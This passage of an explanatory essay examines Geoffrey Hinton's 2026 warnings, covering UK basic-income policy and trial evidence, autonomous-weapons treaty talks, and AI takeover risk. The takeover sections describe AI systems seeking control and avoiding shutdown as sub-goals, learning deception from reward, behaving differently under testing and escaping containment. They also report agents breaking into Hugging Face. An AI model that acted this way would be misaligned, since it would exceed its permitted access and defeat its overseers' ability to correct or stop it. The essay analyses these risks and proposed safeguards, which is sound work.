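Hinton had weaker evidence when he told the August audience that experiments in Britain had shown a basic income to be "very effective". Wales has run a pilot for young people leaving care, as the London Assembly's *Universal Basic Income in London* (2025) notes, but they are a small group with unusual needs. Big Issue's *Could Andy Burnham introduce a universal basic income?* (2026) says more carefully that there have been plenty of basic income trials but that a universal basic income is untested.

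The self-respect objection shows that a UBI is incomplete, not mistaken. People lose self-respect when they lose their jobs, whether the state then pays them a UBI, a means-tested benefit or nothing. The objection counts against a UBI only if the same money could have kept them in worthwhile work. Retraining might do that while employers still need people. If machines can eventually do everything better, as Hinton expects, it's hard to see how a government could restore self-respect by inventing jobs.

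Joanna Bryson, who teaches AI governance at the Hertie School in Berlin, is more worried about power. She argues in *Basic Income Is Posthumanist* (2025) that employment gives people security because others depend on them. People who live on a payment and contribute nothing that the rich or the state needs become expendable, "at least in the eyes of tyrants", and a government short of money can stop paying them. She would rather raise minimum wages and enforce decent working conditions.

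The worry about dependence is serious. Marinescu similarly worries that the people who get rich from AI will later ask why they should pay for everybody else's problems. But pensioners also live on state payments, and in democracies they are hardly expendable, because they vote. Bryson's alternative suits a world in which employers still need most people. It does little for people without jobs, and a higher minimum wage makes a human worker more expensive compared with a machine.

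### What the trials measured

OpenResearch, an organisation that Altman helped to fund, ran a trial that provides unusually detailed evidence on whether people stop working. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,000 low-income people in two US states who received $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and a control group of 2,000 who received $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and were randomly assigned to the two groups. The larger payment raised household income by about 40%.

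According to the version revised in September 2025, the payment cut the share of people working or looking for work by 3.9 percentage points. Recipients worked one to two hours less a week, and their partners cut back by about as much. Excluding the payments, recipients' own income fell by about $1,800 a year compared with the control group. They mostly used the extra time for leisure. They did not find better jobs, and the researchers found no clear increase in new businesses. Well-being improved in the first year and then returned to the control group's level.

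These effects are moderate. Most recipients did not give up work, but the results don't support the hope that free money lets people find better jobs or start companies. American trials as a whole look more encouraging. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a review from the American Enterprise Institute, found that employment rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points across 30 randomised trials, but only four of the trials paid at least 500 people.

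Finland's social insurance agency tested a basic income in 2017 and 2018 by paying 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month, which they continued to receive if they found a job. In the second year they worked about six days more than the comparison group, and they reported better well-being. The government tightened the rules for unemployment benefits during the trial, so the payment may not explain the whole difference in work. A colleague of Bryson's teaches the trial as a failed experiment, but Bryson finds the result on well-being interesting.

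None of these trials tested a UBI under mass job loss. The American recipients could choose between working and not working because employers were hiring. If AI had taken most of the jobs they could do, the measured drop in work would matter less, since anyone who left a job would free it for somebody who wanted it. Outside donors or the existing state budget funded the trials, whereas a national scheme would tax the earnings of many recipients, which could discourage work further. Three years is also too short for people to plan their lives around the payment. And payments to 1,000 people scattered over two states could not affect rents, wages or attitudes to unemployment as payments to everyone might.

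### British policy since 2024

The Conservative government had no plans for a UBI in May 2024, and Labour's first answer was similar. In July 2025 the Department for Work and Pensions said it was not considering a UBI as an alternative social security system, according to Parallel Parliament's *Basic Income* (2025).

Lord Stockwood, the investment minister, sounded more open in January 2026. He told the *Financial Times* that Britain would have to "soft-land those industries that go away" with "some sort of UBI" and lifelong retraining, though a payment only for workers in those industries would not be universal. He had previously suggested taxing technology companies to pay for it. Rogelberg took his remarks to mean that the government was weighing a UBI, but Eastern Eye's *UK may consider universal basic income as AI disrupts jobs* reported more cautiously that people had discussed the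 idea but not adopted it.

Nothing came of it in the following months. In March a member of the House of Lords asked about temporary income support for displaced workers, and the minister pointed to the new AI and the Future of Work Unit, according to Parallel Parliament's *Employment* (2026). On 8 July a member of the Business and Trade Committee asked how productivity gains from AI would feed into wages. Kate Dearden, a minister, replied that AI, if used well, "absolutely leads to better productivity, growth in wages". Hinton argues for a UBI because he expects that those gains will not raise wages.

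Andy Burnham, who was Britain's prime minister by late July, had previously supported a universal basic income, the Big Issue reported. His government has so far concentrated on training and research. In September the Department for Work and Pensions did not mention a basic income when it listed its measures against job displacement in UK Parliament's *Employment* (2026). The measures it listed were a new AI Economics Institute, free AI training with a target of 10 million workers by 2030, and work placements for young people.

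In November the government backed the main principles of a review by Alan Milburn, a former health secretary, into the roughly one million people aged 16 to 24 who are not in education, employment or training. EconoTimes' *UK Backs Core Milburn Reforms, Sets Out Welfare Plans in Stages* (2026) reported that full plans would follow in a White Paper in 2027. Milburn proposes a means-tested Youth Allowance that places obligations on recipients, which makes it almost the opposite of a UBI. Lee argues that it would preserve the penalty for earning more, although Milburn would let young people do some part-time work before their payments fell.

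As of early December 2026, Britain has announced no plan for a universal basic income. When Burnham set up a Cabinet committee on AI on 30 November, the announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), concerned human control of AI and defence against cyberattacks.

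## The warnings about military AI and takeover

Most of Hinton's *Newsnight* interview was about human control of AI, which is also the concern of Burnham's new committee. He warned that machines might soon decide for themselves whom to kill, and that AI systems might eventually try to take control of people against their will. Neither warning depends on his economic argument, so someone could accept both warnings and still reject a basic income.

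### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human deciding on each attack. Hinton told *Newsnight* he was most concerned about the point at which AI systems "can autonomously make the decision to kill people", TechSpot reported. He thought governments were unwilling to limit military AI. According to HRreview, he compared the race between the West, Russia and China to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. One exception came a few weeks earlier, when the United States pledged never to put AI in control of its nuclear weapons and urged China and Russia to promise the same. But a nuclear power presumably loses little by making that pledge, whereas it could lose a battle by giving up autonomous drones.

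Hinton wanted a ban, which HRreview described as covering all military use of AI. That would presumably rule out even software that sorts satellite photographs. Reports of his earlier campaigning mention only lethal autonomous weapons, and HRreview also made his remarks on basic income sound stronger than they were, so it seems safer to assume he meant only those weapons. He expected weaker rules like the Geneva Conventions, which protect civilians, prisoners and the wounded in war, and he thought even those would come only after terrible events. In RTÉ's *Godfather of AI warns of 'battle robots' of the future*, from the previous month, he gave chemical weapons as the precedent. Governments agreed to ban their use in war in 1925, after the gas attacks of the First World War.

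He also told RTÉ that "battle robots" would make it easier for rich countries to wage war on smaller, poorer ones. He used to think that "we should try very hard to prevent lethal autonomous weapons" (*'Godfather of AI' Says War in Ukraine Changed His View*, 2026), and in 2025 he was alarmed that Google had dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons (RNZ, 2025). He changed his mind because drones have helped Ukraine hold off a larger country. "Ukraine is surviving because of drones," he said (TechBriefly, 2026). "I think it's more complicated than I used to think," he told NBC News in June 2026 (Çıtak, 2026).

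The use of drones in Ukraine is a weaker argument against a ban than it sounds, because human pilots steer many of them. A country could keep those drones and still give up weapons that pick their own targets. But jamming cuts the radio link between pilot and drone, which gives both armies a reason to let the drone finish the attack without a pilot.

In November 2026 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to start drafting an "instrument" on autonomous weapons, but they left open whether it would be legally binding. The convention is a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, and 128 states belong to it, according to Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

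In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) reports that a clear majority of states backed a proposal early in the week to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Russia objected to the word "negotiate", and by half past three on the last morning states had agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument. The text also no longer included the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". Løvold blames the United States as well for weakening the text. He plainly wants a treaty, as does the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

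So Hinton's remark about unwilling governments was too broad. Most governments in Geneva would have accepted negotiations on binding limits, but the holdouts included two of the world's strongest military powers.

The United States is meanwhile reorganising its forces around drones. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. He too cited Ukraine, and concluded that an army needs a system for adapting quickly (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). According to an internal memo of 30 November, the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress must authorise a new command, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if Congress did not act.

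The memo describes something more modest than the command's name suggests. The command's stated mission is to build and sustain affordable unmanned equipment on a large scale, and a human operator can still approve every strike by an unmanned drone. The plan is therefore not evidence that the Pentagon intends to let machines decide whom to kill. But once the Pentagon has built careers and supply chains around unmanned weapons, it will probably be less willing to accept strict limits on them.

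### How an ordinary goal could lead to takeover

In Hinton's account, takeover starts when someone gives an AI system a goal and leaves it to work out the means. It can happen without anyone programming the AI to seize power, and without the AI resenting people. The system adopts sub-goals, which are aims that help it reach the goal it was given. An AI agent that has to organise a conference, for instance, will adopt the sub-goal of finding a venue.

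Some sub-goals help with almost any goal. A system with more money, computing power and access to machines can usually get more done, and a system that is switched off can't finish its task. A capable enough planner may therefore try to gain control and avoid being switched off, whatever its original goal. If people stand in its way and it is much more capable than they are, it may take control from them. "That's the way to get stuff done," Hinton told the *Atlantic* in September 2026, according to *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026).

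Hinton gave the example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best way was to get rid of people. A really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide in order to live in a better world. Hinton found this only partly reassuring, because a system can understand what people meant without making their well-being its main concern. At present, he said, the main concern of AI systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them".

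Control is clearly useful for most goals. It is less certain that this would lead an AI system to attempt a takeover, because seizing control is difficult and risky, and a system with a short, narrow task, such as booking a flight, would gain nothing from it. The mechanism is more plausible for systems that pursue broad goals over long periods with little supervision. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident shows that AI systems can adopt harmful means that nobody asked for in pursuit of a goal, but it does not show that they would seek lasting control over people or could keep it.

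Two other points Hinton made on *Newsnight* explain why developers might not catch the problem in time. According to Asia Business Daily's *'AI Daebu' Hinton*, he said there was already evidence of language models trying to deceive their users and complained that companies were rushing out products without putting enough effort into safety.

Huxiu's *AI教父"辛顿最新警告：人类可能只剩一两年准备时间* (2026) summarises an October 2026 interview in which Hinton explained where deception by AI models might come from. Models first learn from human writing, which contains plenty of lying and manipulation as well as kindness. Developers then reward the answers they like, which may teach a model to behave well, or to look good to whoever is marking the answers. Developers can't easily tell which has happened from a test alone. Competition makes this worse, since a company that delays a release to find out may lose customers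 to one that doesn't.

### What his probabilities measure

On *Newsnight* Hinton guessed that there was a one-in-two chance that in five to 20 years, or between 2029 and 2044, people would "have to confront the problem of AI trying to take over". Asia Business Daily reported this as a 50% chance that AI would dominate human society. That is a much stronger claim, because an attempt can fail, and people might stop one quickly by shutting a system down.

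Hinton's better-known estimate is a 10–20% chance that AI will wipe people out. He gave it on *The Diary of a CEO* in June 2025, but said "I just don't know" whether AI would take over, according to The Knowledge's *What keeps the "godfather of AI" up at night*. He compared AI to a cuddly tiger cub that we have to train so it won't want to kill us when it grows up.

The two numbers don't conflict, because one concerns an attempt and the other concerns the worst possible result. Suppose they covered the same period, and suppose that AI could wipe people out only after an attempted takeover. Then:

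chance of being wiped out = chance of an attempt × chance that an attempt ends that way

If there is a 50% chance that AI attempts a takeover and a 10% chance that it wipes out humanity, then 20% of attempts would end in humanity being wiped out (0.10 ÷ 0.50). If the chance of being wiped out is 20%, the share rises to 40%. Hinton has not drawn this inference.

Both assumptions are doubtful. Constantin gives the period for the 10–20% estimate only as "the coming decades", and PureSource News reports that in mid-2026 Hinton put it at 30 years. A longer period leaves more time for attempts. For example, if the chance of an attempt over 30 years were 75%, the implied share would fall to between 13% and 27%. It would fall further if part of the danger came from people using AI to design a virus, since that requires no takeover attempt.

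Hinton doesn't seem to treat his figures as precise. In April 2024 he told RTÉ that the chance of machines taking over was about 10–20%, the same range he later gave for humanity being wiped out. If both figures were exact and covered the same period, every successful takeover would have to kill everyone. He more likely uses the range to mean that these outcomes are unlikely but far too likely to ignore. Nvidia's Huang complained that the estimate was "not grounded on science". He is right that there are no past takeovers from which to calculate the risk, but that doesn't make it small.

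### LeCun's reply

In 2023 LeCun called the alleged threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous". His main reason, set out in a 2019 *Scientific American* essay with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, is that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. People have that desire because they evolved as social animals, for whom dominance had advantages, and machines did not evolve this way. He has also argued that engineers can build limits into a system's goals, and that human-level AI is too far off for anyone to know yet how to make it safe. He says people wouldn't build it if it turned out to be unsafe.

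Hinton's mechanism doesn't require an inherited drive, because a system can seek control as a means to some other goal. The point about evolution therefore doesn't answer him, though it is a good answer to films in which robots hate us. The argument about limits is stronger, because the mechanism fails if engineers can reliably rule out harmful sub-goals. The remaining questions are whether they can do this for a system more capable than they are, and whether companies would hold back a profitable product that they weren't sure about. Hinton's complaint about competition is a reason to doubt that companies would.

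The claim that human-level AI is far off has held up less well. In the October interview, Hinton described giving GPT, OpenAI's model, a half-formed idea about an algorithm he had worked on 30 years earlier. The model pointed out a problem, suggested an experiment and ran it, then repeated it on a larger dataset within minutes. A graduate student would once have taken a week to get results. Hinton still chose the question and judged the answer, but the model worked much more like a human researcher than the chatbots of 2023 did.

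That same month, Hinton told the *Telegraph* that AI was already conscious. LeCun, who has not softened his position, called such talk an "illusion" and warned against panic, according to Вильтовский's article *«Нам конец»* on the Russian site Lifehacker. But Hinton's takeover mechanism doesn't require AI to be conscious, only to plan well.

### What Hinton now proposes

Superintelligence usually means AI that is better than people at almost all intellectual tasks. In October 2026 Hinton said superintelligence was plausible within about ten years, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026). He thinks there may be only one or two years to prepare, because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. In September he, Bengio and others, including OpenAI's chief scientist, published a paper on how better AI could speed up the research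 that produces still better AI. They acknowledged that the evidence was preliminary and that shortages of computing power or data could slow the process, Huxiu reported.

Since 2025, Hinton has argued that developers should build AI that cares about people. He proposes giving models "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He says the only example he knows of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one is a mother controlled by her baby (Fortune, 2025).

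The proposal targets the right part of the mechanism Hinton describes, the system's main goal, since a system that mainly wanted our well-being would have a strong reason not to harm us. But nobody knows how to build a maternal instinct into AI, and Hinton has asked whether it would last in a system that could rewrite its own code. It might, because a system that cared about people would have a reason not to delete that concern, but only if developers got the instinct right to begin with. The proposal offers more hope of avoiding extinction than of avoiding takeover, because even a lasting instinct would not keep people in charge. Mothers make most of the decisions for their babies, and Hinton accepts that even a very benevolent superintelligence would push people aside when its task required it.

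He wants governments to make developers show that an advanced model is safe before they release it, as drug companies must for a new medicine, and to have independent evaluators check the evidence. He considers AI's benefits too great to give up, so he does not want to stop it, and he says regulation should work like a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes. When Amodei proposed slowing the development of the most advanced models, Hinton gave the plan an A and Amodei's courage an A+. But he told the *Atlantic* that a voluntary slowdown was only better than nothing.

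Approval would move the burden of proof from the public to the companies. But a deceptive model, unlike a pill, might behave differently because it is being tested. Approval before release also comes too late for one of the dangers Hinton describes. A model stored as a file does nothing, he said in the October interview, but a company has to run it to test it, and a capable enough model might escape during the test.

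Containment, which means keeping a model on the computers where its developers put it, is meant to deal with that danger. On 13 October 2026, Constantin reported, Hinton, Bengio and about 400 other scientists published an open letter calling for a global body to write containment rules for models with hacking abilities and keep a log of failures. This request is much narrower than a ban, and governments could agree to it without settling whether superintelligence is near. They would still have to let outsiders inspect some of their most valuable technology, or at least trust the companies to report their own failures.

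In November, Hinton warned that governments might not regulate AI properly until after a serious AI incident, according to TechRadar's *'It might be that we would have been better off never developing*. He had made a similar prediction about autonomous weapons two years earlier.
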